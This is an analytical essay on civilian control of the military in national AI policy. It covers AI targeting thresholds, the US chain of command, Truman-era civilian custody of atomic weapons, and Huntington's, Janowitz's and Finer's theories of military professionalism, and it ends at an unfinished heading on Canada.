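# Civilian control and military expertise in national AI policy

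## The question, the people involved and the kinds of military AI

Civilian control of the military is the rule that elected or politically appointed civilians have the final say over military policy and the use of force. Officers advise those civilians on the options, the risks and the likely results, then carry out their decisions. In the United States the rule rests on the Constitution, which makes the president commander in chief and gives Congress the power to declare war, raise forces and pay for them. How much weight civilians owe to military advice has been disputed since at least the atomic bomb, and artificial intelligence has renewed the dispute. Armed forces now use software to pick out targets, handle paperwork and steer weapons, and officers usually know more about its use in war than the politicians who are accountable for the results.

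A targeting program gives every candidate a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which the program proposes a strike. Most of the difficulty lies in that choice, because a high threshold misses real enemies and a low one flags more people who are not enemies.

+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024) reports that the Israeli army decided how far to rely on AI in choosing targets in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers described a program that rated almost every resident from 1 to 100 on the likelihood of being a militant. About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, staff manually checked several hundred of the names it had flagged and found 90 percent of them correctly linked to Hamas. The army then let officers act on the ratings with hardly any further checking. On days without enough targets, a senior officer said, "we attacked at a lower threshold." The Israeli military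 rejects this account. It calls such programs auxiliary tools and says that an analyst independently examines every target.

American presidents have sometimes made the choice themselves, and civilian control has both tightened and loosened the rules. For certain counterterrorism strikes, the Obama administration required "near certainty" that the approved target was present. The first Trump administration reportedly lowered that to "reasonable certainty", while still requiring near certainty that no civilian would be hurt, according to Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting*. In 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that eased limits on strikes outside conventional battlefields and widened the range of people commanders may target, CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported.

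But software can't apply a phrase like "near certainty" until someone translates it into settings, and whoever does that is making policy, whatever their rank. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool from the software company Palantir in which the user chooses how far around a target to search for signs of civilians, which lists of data to search and how many such checks to run. Australia has a similar gap between principles and settings. Its commanders must answer for AI recommendations that they have ninety seconds to consider and cannot fully audit. A writer for The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, complains that the country's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 offers principles without an operational standard.

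### What a system can do, how to fight with it and what to risk

Choosing a score involves three questions that require different knowledge: what the system can do, how a force should fight with it, and what risks the country will accept in using it.

Engineers can measure how often the program recognises a Russian tank. Carol Kuntz's *Help Wanted*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, shows why that is not enough. Suppose the program finds Russian tanks very accurately, but a member of the coalition also drives them. The program is still accurate, but a commander who relies on it will fire on allied forces. An officer is far more likely than an engineer to notice this problem because it concerns the operation.

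How much error to accept is a separate question. In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the Pentagon's main AI programme, passed on the argument that the answer depends on the setting. In a stretch of ocean that merchant ships have had time to leave, an algorithm that detects something without knowing which ship it is may be good enough. In a city full of civilians, the tolerance for error is much lower. Officers can estimate how many civilians remain and what harm holding fire will do, but military training does not teach them how many mistaken deaths a country should accept. *Civil–Military Relations in Democracy*, by Risa Brooks, an American scholar of civil-military relations, gives elected leaders the final say because they represent the population and are accountable to it. Officers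 can fairly reply that caution also causes deaths, often among their own soldiers.

In practice, the three questions overlap. One of the officers who spoke about Lavender said that the number of targets depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is", and a source who had worked with the programmers said that they had included civil defence workers in the training data. The accuracy figure looked technical but depended on a decision about who counts as an enemy. This complicates any scheme that gives officers a protected sphere of their own, such as the "objective control" that the political scientist Samuel Huntington proposed in 1957.

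Kuntz wants civilian approval where the questions overlap. She would require targeting and firing algorithms to be explicitly approved in the rules of engagement, which the defence secretary approves for each operation. (Rules of engagement are the directives that tell forces "when, where, how, and against whom" they may use force, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026).) At the Army War College, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff designed a controller that raises or lowers the amount of human review during targeting, based on the algorithm's confidence and the risk acceptable to the commander. Letting the commander set the acceptable risk makes sense where conditions change by the hour and no secretary could keep up. It makes less sense if the commander's superiors are shouting for more targets, as the Israeli officers said theirs were.

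### The people and the chain of command

Under the U.S. Code's *Combatant commands* provisions, the American military chain of command runs from the president to the defence secretary to a combatant commander, a four-star officer who leads forces in one part of the world or for one function, such as space. The army, navy and air force departments instead man, train and equip the forces that combatant commanders use, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* sets out.

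A combatant commander may employ forces "as he considers necessary" for the mission, unless the president or the secretary directs otherwise. If they give no direction on the targeting score, the commander decides how to use it.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, made up of a chairman, a vice chairman and the heads of the services, advise but do not command. Their present role dates from the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986. Until then the separate services held the real power in the department, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Campaign for Goldwater-Nichols*, and the chiefs gave their advice as a body. General David C. Jones, an air force officer who had chaired them, began the campaign for change four years before the act passed. Congress made the chairman alone the principal military adviser to the president, the National Security Council and the defence secretary. Under the U.S.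 Code's *Joint Chiefs of Staff* (2023) chapter, he outranks every other officer but may command none of them. The president may send messages to the combatant commanders through him, and the secretary may ask him to oversee their work, but neither gives him authority to command. A single adviser gives clearer advice than a committee, but his view is easier to mistake for that of the whole military, so it matters that a chief who disagrees can submit a separate opinion, which the chairman must present alongside his own.

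The secretary's civilian staff has its own authority over AI. The office of the under secretary for policy issued the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). The secretary can also reorganise the department. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026, and two months later an internal memo set deadlines for it, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

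Brooks points out that civilian staff have difficulty gaining the knowledge they need because they lack the schooling that officers receive at each stage of their careers. Civilians can also listen too little to officers. She cites Anit Mukherjee's study of India, where bureaucrats firmly control the armed forces. Mukherjee found that the bureaucrats' habit of discounting officers' expertise had damaged procurement, operations and defence planning.

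Congress writes the laws, approves spending, confirms senior officers and questions them in hearings, though Brooks reports worries that its committee staffs are overworked and sometimes have too little expertise. Its members can also press the secretary directly. When a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a quick rewrite of the autonomous weapons directive, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the danger if the new version cut short testing or restricted the judgement of commanders and operators. Gallego was a civilian legislator defending officers' judgement against a civilian secretary, and disputes over military AI will often divide civilians in this way.

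Retired officers and technology companies are outside the chain of command. But the companies know things about the software that neither officers nor civilian officials can easily check, and they can withdraw from military projects. Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, after employees protested in 2018. Palantir replaced Google and built Anthropic's language model into the resulting software. Anthropic had a dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 over limits on the model's use.

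### How officers shape policy

Private advice has the clearest legal basis of any channel, and the public sees the least of it. Officers also testify before Congress when committees call them, and any member of the Joint Chiefs may make recommendations to Congress after first informing the secretary.

Officers' less visible work may matter more. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is legally required to identify new capabilities that technology makes possible, rank the gaps in what the forces can do and recommend a budget for each combatant command. Lower-ranking officers help shape the software itself. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps worked with companies to turn Project Maven into a usable tool. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people from the corps matched the performance of a cell from the 2003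 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. Legislators weighing the next budget request have little evidence of their own to compare with such a result.

Officers also largely control doctrine, the written guidance on how forces fight, and the chairman is responsible for developing it for operations that involve several services. A change in doctrine could change whether some weapons count as semi-autonomous, even if the weapons themselves stayed the same. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can already operate with full autonomy and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict how troops use them.

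Officers also speak publicly. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, has described a "hellscape" of autonomous and other platforms that would hold off a Chinese invasion of Taiwan for a month, and he calls on industry to do more. Retirement removes most of the remaining restraints on what officers say in public. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer in March 2026 that analysts had once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data. Other retired officers join defence firms, and a few go into government. James Mattis and Lloyd Austin, both former generals, needed waivers from Congress to become defence secretary so soon after leaving the military.

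### The kinds of military AI

A decision-support system is software that sorts information, proposes targets or suggests plans for a person who then decides. The leading American example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how it works. The system combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other data, from 179 sources at one command in 2024. Computer vision software, which recognises objects in images, draws a yellow box around a possible target. The user selects the box, compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result. A person makes each choice, but the software arranges what they see, and the known danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

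Large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to produce text, also do staff work. One tool inside Maven helps officials decide which intelligence they may share with which ally, and its library of disclosure policy runs on such a model. A mistake there could leak a secret or hold back a warning, but it would not fire a weapon. The Pentagon is also testing AI for managing classified information, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). Classification governs what the public and many of its representatives can learn about the military, so this trial involves more than clerical work.

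An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a person. The Israeli Harpy has done this for decades. It flies to an area, searches for the signal of an enemy radar and dives on the source. People choose when and where to launch it, but nobody approves the individual radar it attacks.

The boundaries between these kinds of military AI are disputed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. This definition could bring parts of Maven and similar systems under rules written with drones and missiles in mind. A narrower definition would leave the same software outside those rules.

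All this makes "AI" too broad a term for policy. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) shows that an objection to one system often does not apply to another. A face-recognition program may make errors because of how people look, and a program that listens to intercepted radio may make them because of how people talk. Software that recommends targets tempts people to hand over a moral decision, whereas the objections to a missile that guides itself over the last few hundred metres are mostly about reliability. Assessing reliability also requires details about the particular system. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile, for example, uses an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 image frames, which Wood and colleagues calculate is only about four to nine hours of video.

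Officials still use the broad word "AI" when they write policy. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to require that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The phrase covers both a model that files documents and a model that helps to aim weapons. Such broad wording also obscures the limits of an officer's expertise. A general who asks for deference on "AI" is asking for it both on questions that officers are trained to answer and on questions that they aren't. A naval officer, for example, has good grounds for an opinion on where to release a radar-hunting weapon, but no special insight into why a language model invents a fact.

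## Civilian custody of the atomic bomb, 1945 to 1953

The United States had already had to divide such questions between officers and civilians for the atomic bomb. Officers had run the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the bomb, and in 1945 hardly anyone outside it understood the weapon. On 13 July, three days before the first test, an army general took formal possession of the plutonium from the scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory by signing a receipt for it. The Pentagon did not gain full custody of the weapons at its own storage sites until fourteen years later, according to the once top-secret *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy).

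President Harry Truman had little part in planning the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, later called Truman's role a decision not to upset existing plans. Truman took control after the second bomb fell. On 10 August 1945 Groves reported that another would be ready in about a week, and the army chief of staff, George Marshall, replied that nobody was to release it over Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible, according to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* on the website The President and the Bomb.

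Five days after taking the decision to use the bomb away from military officers, the president ordered the government to release nothing about the bomb's design, production or use in war without his approval. The order, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published, also limited public discussion of the bomb.

### The May-Johnson bill and the law that replaced it

The army helped draft the first bill to govern atomic energy in peacetime, as The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains. This bill, the May-Johnson bill, proposed a part-time board with sweeping powers. Serving officers could sit on the board and could also hold the full-time posts of administrator and deputy administrator, which would carry most of the daily power.

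Truman at first urged Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill quickly. Groves testified for it, as did Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the civilians who had led wartime science. They argued that only government control could prevent misuse. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says that the leading project physicists Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer thought the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had misgivings. Lower-ranking scientists at the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories objected to continued military control over research and wanted to exchange information freely again now that the war was over. TIME's *The Guilty Men* reports that some even talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown. Their protests flooded the House Military Affairs Committee, and Truman withdrew his support.

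The opponents had different concerns. In a 1948 law review article on the campaign, Byron Miller distinguished people who saw a choice between war and peace from those who feared abuse by "brass hats". Scientists complained of arbitrary decisions and of officers who showed little interest in understanding their work. By Miller's account, only a few people made the democratic argument that armed forces with authoritarian training would not respond adequately to the public will.

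Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute bill on 20 December 1945. Groves opposed it because he thought it weak on security and because it gave civilians custody of the weapons. Congress passed the bill the following summer, and Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The act created an Atomic Energy Commission of five full-time civilian members, with a civilian general manager, to develop, make and keep atomic weapons. A joint committee of the House and Senate would oversee the commission. Late changes, which many of the scientists opposed, added heavy penalties for disclosing atomic secrets.

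Senator Arthur Vandenberg insisted that there must not be "a single closed door" to Congress or the military, and his compromise kept a place for officers in the system. His amendment set up a Military Liaison Committee, through which the armed forces and the commission could exchange information and argue over policy. The act also required an officer to head the commission's division for military uses. Officers could therefore learn about the programme and advise on it, but they could not take custody of the bombs.

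The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 contained no rule on who could order an atomic attack. It let the president direct the Atomic Energy Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces "for such use as he deems necessary", and otherwise the commission kept them. Civilian custody therefore restricted use, because the armed forces could not use a weapon until the president had it delivered to them.

### What custody meant

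In May 1948 the Military Liaison Committee defined custody as accounting for the weapons and their parts, guarding them, inspecting them, repairing them where possible and making them available for training and scientific study. The bombs of the period had two separable parts, a nuclear component, which was a capsule of fissile material, and the non-nuclear assembly that surrounded it. The assembly could not produce a nuclear explosion without the capsule. Until the spring of 1950 the commission held both parts in the United States, except when it lent weapons to the military for short exercises.

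In April 1947 Truman was shocked to learn that the country had only about 13 atomic weapons, none of them assembled, and no competent teams to assemble them. Officials had left the number blank in the written report, and David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told it to the president aloud. If the number was too secret to write in a report to the White House, ordinary members of Congress and voters had no way to judge whether the military needed more bombs, or whether the threat to use them was as strong as it sounded.

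The military began pressing to regain custody of the bomb almost as soon as it lost it. Its best argument was about readiness. In a memorandum, General Kenneth Nichols, who had succeeded Groves as head of the military's atomic weapons organisation, argued that command should run in a single line from the president to the units that would fight. He wrote that if two agencies controlled one function, confusion rather than neglect might prevent an essential act. He also argued that the men who would use the bomb in battle needed experience handling, assembling and repairing it.

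Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, answered that the weapons were too complicated for military custody. They needed constant inspection by highly skilled people, who would also find ways to improve them, and he did not believe officers could learn to do this. But officers lacked experience with the bombs partly because the commission held them, and a few years of training could remove his objection. Donald Carpenter, a former arms company executive who chaired the liaison committee, thought the military had already shown it could do everything except the scientific inspection. He proposed to transfer the stockpile and give the commission's scientists access to it, but Lilienthal refused.

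### Truman's refusal in 1948

The dispute reached Truman on 21 July 1948, four weeks after the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. He had sent B-29 bombers to Europe, but the atomic bombs remained in the United States. The historian Alex Wellerstein reconstructs the meeting in *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), largely from Lilienthal's diary. James Forrestal, the first defence secretary, asked for custody of the whole stockpile, with the unanimous support of the Joint Chiefs and the three service secretaries. Besides the arguments about command and training, he said that the military could disperse the bombs for faster delivery and that its experience would improve their design.

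Lilienthal repeated that only the commission had the necessary expertise, but he put more weight on principle and said that the choice was the president's. Stuart Symington, the air force secretary, then compared the bomb to goods that a manufacturer improves after customers complain to its salesmen. Truman replied that people had to understand "that this isn't a military weapon". He said that it killed women, children and unarmed people, and that the government had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon.

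Lilienthal's diary shows that he enjoyed his opponents' embarrassment. But the defence side's own note of the meeting, which the National Security Archive holds as *Meeting at the White House* (1948), matches his account on the main point. According to the note, Truman said that the responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he proposed to keep it.

Forrestal, Symington, and Royall, the army secretary, were civilians too. The meeting was a contest between two groups of civilian appointees, one of which had taken up the officers' case. Truman could have granted the request without legally breaching civilian control. He objected that men who thought of the bomb as ordinary equipment would be too ready to use it.

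Truman announced his refusal three days later. His written reply to Forrestal cited public policy, the close connection between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing arrangement and the world situation. Only the first reason was a matter of principle, and Forrestal understood that Truman might reconsider after the November election.

In May, Royall had asked who could authorise an atomic attack, a question that custody did not settle, and suggested that the Joint Chiefs might do so on their own initiative. The National Security Council's answer, a paper called NSC-30, left the planning to the military and the decision to the president. Truman tacitly approved it in September 1948. The paper was secret, and the council's draft of it, *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, warned against publicly debating the use of the bomb on moral grounds because the Soviet Union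 might take such a debate for weakness. This was a reasonable fear during the blockade, but the secrecy meant that the public had no say on the rule that would govern a nuclear war.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1950

Civilians also had trouble checking what the military said it needed, because they knew less about its plans. When the services asked for a large increase in bomb production in 1949, Truman told the secretaries of state and defence and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, David Lilienthal, to review the request together. Lilienthal considered it arbitrary, and came to believe that the new defence secretary, Louis Johnson, would not let the State Department or the commission into military planning. The review was still in draft when Truman announced, on 23 September, that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Congress now wanted more weapons regardless of what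 the review found.

Some officials wanted a much bigger bomb. The "super", or hydrogen bomb, would use an atomic explosion to fuse deuterium, a form of hydrogen, and its designers could make it more powerful by adding more deuterium. A civilian, the commissioner Lewis Strauss, began the push for it inside the government by writing to his colleagues after Truman's announcement.

The commission turned to its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists under Oppenheimer. Its report of 30 October (General Advisory Committee 1949) put the chance of producing the super within five years at better than even, but no member supported a high-priority effort to build it. Their reasons were partly technical. Only a full test could show whether a design worked, and they could not tell whether the super would do more damage per dollar than existing bombs. Six members said that the United States should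 never build the super, which might become a weapon "of genocide", and that existing atomic bombs could answer a Soviet super just as effectively. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but they would have made American restraint depend on a Soviet pledge.

These scientists did not oppose nuclear arms. In the same report, they asked for greater efforts to produce battlefield atomic weapons and for studies of how to make more fissile material.

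The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) answered on 23 November that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the super if the United States did not, and that it was "imperative" to find out whether the weapon could work. They argued that it might deter war, that one super could replace several atomic bombs and make better use of scarce ore, and that an American decision not to develop it would not stop anyone else. They thought these considerations decisively outweighed the possible "social, psychological and moral objections".

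The two papers agree on more than their conclusions suggest. The scientists said that building the weapon would not deter the Soviets from building theirs, and the chiefs said that American restraint would not stop them either. These statements could both be true. The two groups disagreed about whether an American atomic arsenal could safely face a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and whether any military gain could justify a weapon of that size. Each group advised on both questions, although physicists had no special authority on the first, which is a military judgement, and officers had none on how to weigh security against mass killing. Henry Smyth, a physicist on the commission, was unusual in admitting to Truman that he was "keenly aware of my lack of special competence in this field".

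The commissioners split three to two against developing the hydrogen bomb. In their memorandum, Lilienthal (1949), *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, they told Truman they felt bound to offer more than expert advice on cost and feasibility. All five thought public discussion was unavoidable and desirable, and they asked the president to begin it with the essential facts. The Joint Chiefs wanted both the decision and any finding about feasibility kept at the highest level of secrecy.

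Some members of Congress knew about the new weapon. Members of the joint committee had visited the laboratories and come back enthusiastic, and McMahon, whose bill had taken the bomb away from the army, became one of the new weapon's strongest supporters. In a letter to Truman, published by the Office of the Historian, he wrote that the weapon's opponents had "lost contact with common sense and reality". But only a small group had this knowledge, and its members could not explain it to the voters.

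On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that he had told the commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In a letter to Lilienthal the same day (Truman, 1950, *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*), he asked for a test of technical feasibility, at a scale and pace that the commission and the Defense Department would set together, and told him to release no further official information without approval. He also ordered the review of strategy that became the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. The paper that recommended this review had raised the question of whether a decision to test feasibility would prejudge the larger decisions that followed. The concern was justified, since the scientists had already warned that nobody could establish feasibility without building and exploding the bomb.

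The United States set off its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear bomb nine months later. The Soviet test supports the chiefs' view that the Soviets could build one, but it does not show that the United States had to go first. In his 1975 *Scientific American* article "The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb", the physicist Herbert York judged that the advisory committee had been "basically correct".

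### How the military got the bombs

By 1950 Bradbury's argument about competence no longer held. The armed forces had about 1,500 trained people at the storage sites, who inspected and maintained the weapons under the commission's supervision. At Site Baker, the commission had eleven employees and the military had about 500. The commission could not have run the site without the military staff and had no plan to try. It still had legal custody, which was meant to keep the bombs out of military hands, but it now depended on the military to look after them.

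The Korean War, which began in June 1950, led to the first physical transfers. The Joint Chiefs wanted to store non-nuclear assemblies in Britain so that bombers there could strike sooner and aircraft would have less to carry across the Atlantic in a crisis. Truman agreed, and approved more for Guam and an aircraft carrier. The nuclear capsules stayed in the United States with the commission. This was a sensible compromise because it gave the military most of the time it wanted to save and left commanders overseas with nothing that could produce a nuclear explosion.

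In the spring of 1951 Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, discovered that the Joint Chiefs had asked Truman for a small number of complete weapons. When Dean went to the White House on 6 April, he found that the president had already decided to approve the request. Dean and his colleagues had assumed that the commission and the State Department would give their views first. Truman made the air force chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, his personal representative for custody of the weapons. Nine weapons went to Guam in June, and Truman never released more.

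Civilian control in the strict sense had survived, because an elected president made the decision. But the 1946 act had also seemed to provide a civilian body with the standing to object, and that check had failed. The act let the president decide on the transfer without consulting the commission.

In the same period, however, the Joint Chiefs rejected as "untimely" a proposal from the liaison committee and the commission to send abroad enough capsules to match the assemblies already there. By December 1951 they had returned to the view that divided responsibility was harming the country. The commission no longer resisted much, and Dean (1952) offered to work out a plan with the Joint Chiefs for whatever further weapons they needed in military custody, subject to the president's approval. In September 1952 Truman accepted a paper under which the Defense Department would hold all the weapons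 kept overseas and as many at home as readiness required, but only the president could authorise their use.

Truman remained wary of applying this principle. When the Joint Chiefs proposed to store non-nuclear assemblies in more foreign countries, he said he did not feel justified in widening the area of risk. He could not check the services' estimates of how quickly they could fly the weapons out, but he added that if they had not overstated that speed, the numbers he had already approved should be enough for any plan he knew of.

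Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, succeeded Truman in January 1953. That June he approved the deployment of capsules to match the assemblies on ships and at bases where the United States did not need another government's consent. The Pentagon history shows that the secretary of state and the commission's chairman both concurred. By the time Eisenhower left office in 1961, the military had physical custody of about 90 percent of more than 18,000 weapons. One reason was fear of a surprise attack. Another was the sealed-pit design, which built the nuclear material permanently into the weapon and so left no separate capsule for civilians to keep. Without that physical barrier, and until engineers added electronic locks, civilian control of the bomb rested on officers' obedience and on the president's sole authority to order its use, some of which Eisenhower delegated to commanders in advance.

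## Huntington's objective and subjective control, and his critics, 1957 to 1964

By the end of the 1950s American officers held most of the country's nuclear weapons, and civilians depended on their obedience. Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) gave what became the best-known account of why officers obey. Major General William Rapp, who once ran the Army War College, has said that soldiers grow up on its logic, starting as junior lieutenants. Canadian and Australian officers study the book too.

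Huntington did not think that law could secure obedience. In *Civilian Control and the Constitution*, published a year before the book, he argued that the Constitution obstructs civilian control. The framers had divided authority over the armed forces between the president and Congress, so in the twentieth century officers who disliked a president's decision could take their case to Congress. Congress several times voted the services money that the president had not asked for, including for a larger air force in 1948 and 1949. In three such cases the president withheld the money.

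A society raises an armed force for protection and then has to fear it. No Left Turns' *Huntington's The Soldier and the State at Fifty* (2007) traces this fear in America to the founding generation. The Cold War made it more pressing because the country now kept a huge force in peacetime. In 1960 the United States had about 2.5 million people in uniform, or 1.38 percent of the population, according to *Huntington is not enough*, Beavis's 2026 article for the Australian Army's research centre. Huntington's aim, as quoted in Nix's *American Civil-Military Relations* (2011), was to "maximize military security at the least sacrifice to other social values".

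### The officer as a professional

Huntington began by classing officers with doctors, lawyers and clergy. He wrote that a profession has three marks: "expertise, responsibility, and corporateness" (quoted in NDU Press, 2017). Expertise is a skill that takes long study and that outsiders lack. Responsibility is the duty to use that skill for society's benefit. Corporateness is the sense of belonging to a body that sets its own standards, decides who may join and disciplines its members. Military professionalism is the combination of all three in an officer corps.

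The officer's expertise is the "management of violence", a phrase Huntington took from the political scientist Harold Lasswell. It includes organising, equipping and planning for a force as well as directing it in combat. Huntington excluded enlisted soldiers from his definition of the profession because they apply violence rather than manage it. He also excluded logisticians, doctors and technical specialists, even those in uniform.

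### Two ways to control an army

Subjective control ties the military to the interests and values of a particular civilian group, party or class. In Huntington's words, quoted in *Huntington in Canada* (Kasurak, 2022), it works by "civilianizing the military, making it the mirror of the state". Huntington objected that civilians are never a single body. Presidents, legislatures, parties and classes compete, and each wants an army in its own image, so the changes they demand may have nothing to do with security.

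Communist party control of the armed forces is the clearest example. In 1918 the Bolsheviks staffed the Red Army with thousands of former tsarist officers they did not trust. They put a political commissar beside each commander, and an order needed the commissar's signature. This kept the army loyal but divided its command. Stalin took away the commissars' power to countersign in 1940, after the army had fought badly against Finland. He restored it in July 1941, when the German invasion revived his doubts about his officers, and removed it again in October 1942. Owens (2015), in *Military Officers*, groups the Soviet political officers with the Nazi SS, which rivalled the regular German army, as cases in which rulers controlled the military by setting one part of it against another.

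The Soviet case supports Huntington's claim that subjective control reduces fighting power, since the party twice loosened its control of the army when it badly needed to win. It also shows that subjective control can last, because the Soviet army never took power from the party. China's army still answers to the Communist Party rather than to the state, and its commissars share command of units.

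Under objective control, civilians decide whether to fight and for what purpose, and a professional, politically neutral military is left to plan and run the operations. Huntington expected this arrangement to make the military both obedient and strong. Officers whom civilians leave alone can spend their careers studying war, which makes them better at it. The work also gives them a distinctive outlook, the "military mind", which is conservative, realistic about danger and devoted to duty. Because they take pride in their skill and regard politics as outside their job, they will serve "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority within the state", as Huntington put it. Political interference damages both obedience and strength, because officers whose promotion depends on a party have good reason to attend to the party rather than to war.

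This reversed the usual American fear of a military caste living apart from society, and it caused an uproar in 1957. Some readers took Huntington's praise of Prussian officers as a defence of militarism. Others disliked his suggestion that liberal America should learn from the conservative values of its soldiers. He had also joined an old quarrel within the army, as Brooks explains in her 2020 article *Paradoxes of Professionalism*. Huntington sided with General Emory Upton, who had wanted a standing force of professionals with authority over operations, against General John Palmer, who had wanted citizen-soldiers with close ties to society.

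### What the argument needs

Objective control works only if people can separate military questions from political ones, and Huntington knew that they overlap. If a commander made a decision on military grounds and then discovered that it had political effects, Huntington thought the commander should defer to the politicians at that point. But if a politician gave an order that was absurd by military standards and had no political implications, Huntington wrote that "the existence of professional standards justifies military disobedience".

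So a theory of obedience also permits disobedience in some cases, and somebody has to decide whether an order has political implications. The 1948 dispute over custody of the atomic bomb centred on a question of that kind, which professional standards could not have settled.

Huntington also requires officers to stay out of politics. Brooks takes this to rule out party activity, public campaigning on defence policy and even weighing political factors when analysing a military problem. But Huntington made obedience part of what "professional" means. *Democracy at Arms*, in the Washington Examiner, sums up his view as holding that a military that does not obey is not professional. A coup by superbly trained officers would then prove only that they were not professionals, so no case could count against the theory. The reviewer John Wahlke complained in 1958 that Huntington had wished away the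 "really hard political problems" of the subject.

### Janowitz and the political officer

The American sociologist Morris Janowitz did not believe that officers could be unpolitical. In *The Professional Soldier* (1960), he agreed that they should keep out of party politics. But senior officers defend budgets, deal with allies and judge how an enemy will react to a threat. He thought it a mistake to call people political only when they hold a worked-out ideology.

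Nuclear weapons strengthened Janowitz's case, because total victory in a war between nuclear powers made little sense. He proposed that the military become a "constabulary" force that was always ready to act, used violence sparingly, and sought stable international relations rather than victory. An officer in such a force has to consider the political effect of moving even a few ships or aircraft, and cannot leave that judgment to someone else.

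Janowitz also doubted that the military could remain separate from civilian society, because new technology was making the daily work of many officers resemble that of civilian engineers and managers. His definition of the officer as an expert in war-making and the organised use of violence was close to Huntington's, but he included medical, legal and education officers in the profession. To keep such officers obedient, he relied on their education, a code of "military honor" and continued ties with civilian society.

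Janowitz describes what senior officers do more accurately than Huntington, but he is less helpful for judging when they have gone too far. An officer who is allowed to think politically about a weapon can easily start to campaign for it, and his own sense of honour is the main restraint on him. Both Janowitz and Huntington made civilian control depend on what officers believe, though they disagreed about what those beliefs should be.

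### Finer and the professional who intervenes

Samuel Finer, a British political scientist, studied armies that had bullied or overthrown governments. In *The Man on Horseback* (1962) he pointed out that armies are better organised than any civilian body and hold the weapons, so their obedience needs explaining more than their revolts do. He ranked the ways they intervene, from ordinary influence, through blackmail and replacing one civilian government with another, to military rule.

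Finer argued that professionalism can itself motivate officers to intervene in politics. Officers may see themselves as servants of the nation rather than of the government of the day, and then decide for themselves what the nation needs. They may claim that only they are competent to judge the size, recruitment and equipment of the forces, which brings them into conflict with ministers over budgets, industry and foreign policy. They may also resent a government that uses them as police against its own citizens. The German and Japanese officer corps had been among the most professional in the world, and both had interfered deeply in politics. In Finer's view, officers are restrained by a separate belief that the civil power is supreme, and by the public's strong attachment to its civilian institutions.

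Brazil's 1964 coup was another case. The country's officers had been preparing to fight subversion at home, and their war college taught economics and politics as well as strategy. The political scientist Alfred Stepan argued in 1973 that this training had persuaded them they could run the country better than the politicians they overthrew. Huntington could reply that these officers had strayed outside the management of violence, but they had done so by widening their own idea of their expertise, and his three marks of a profession do not prevent that.

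Finer's warning about coups has little direct bearing on the United States or Britain, where public attachment to civilian government is strong, but the milder stages of military intervention he describes do apply there. Officers in any democracy can claim that only they are competent to judge a subject, and press that claim through leaks, allies in the legislature and predictions of disaster.

### Canada's long argument with Huntington

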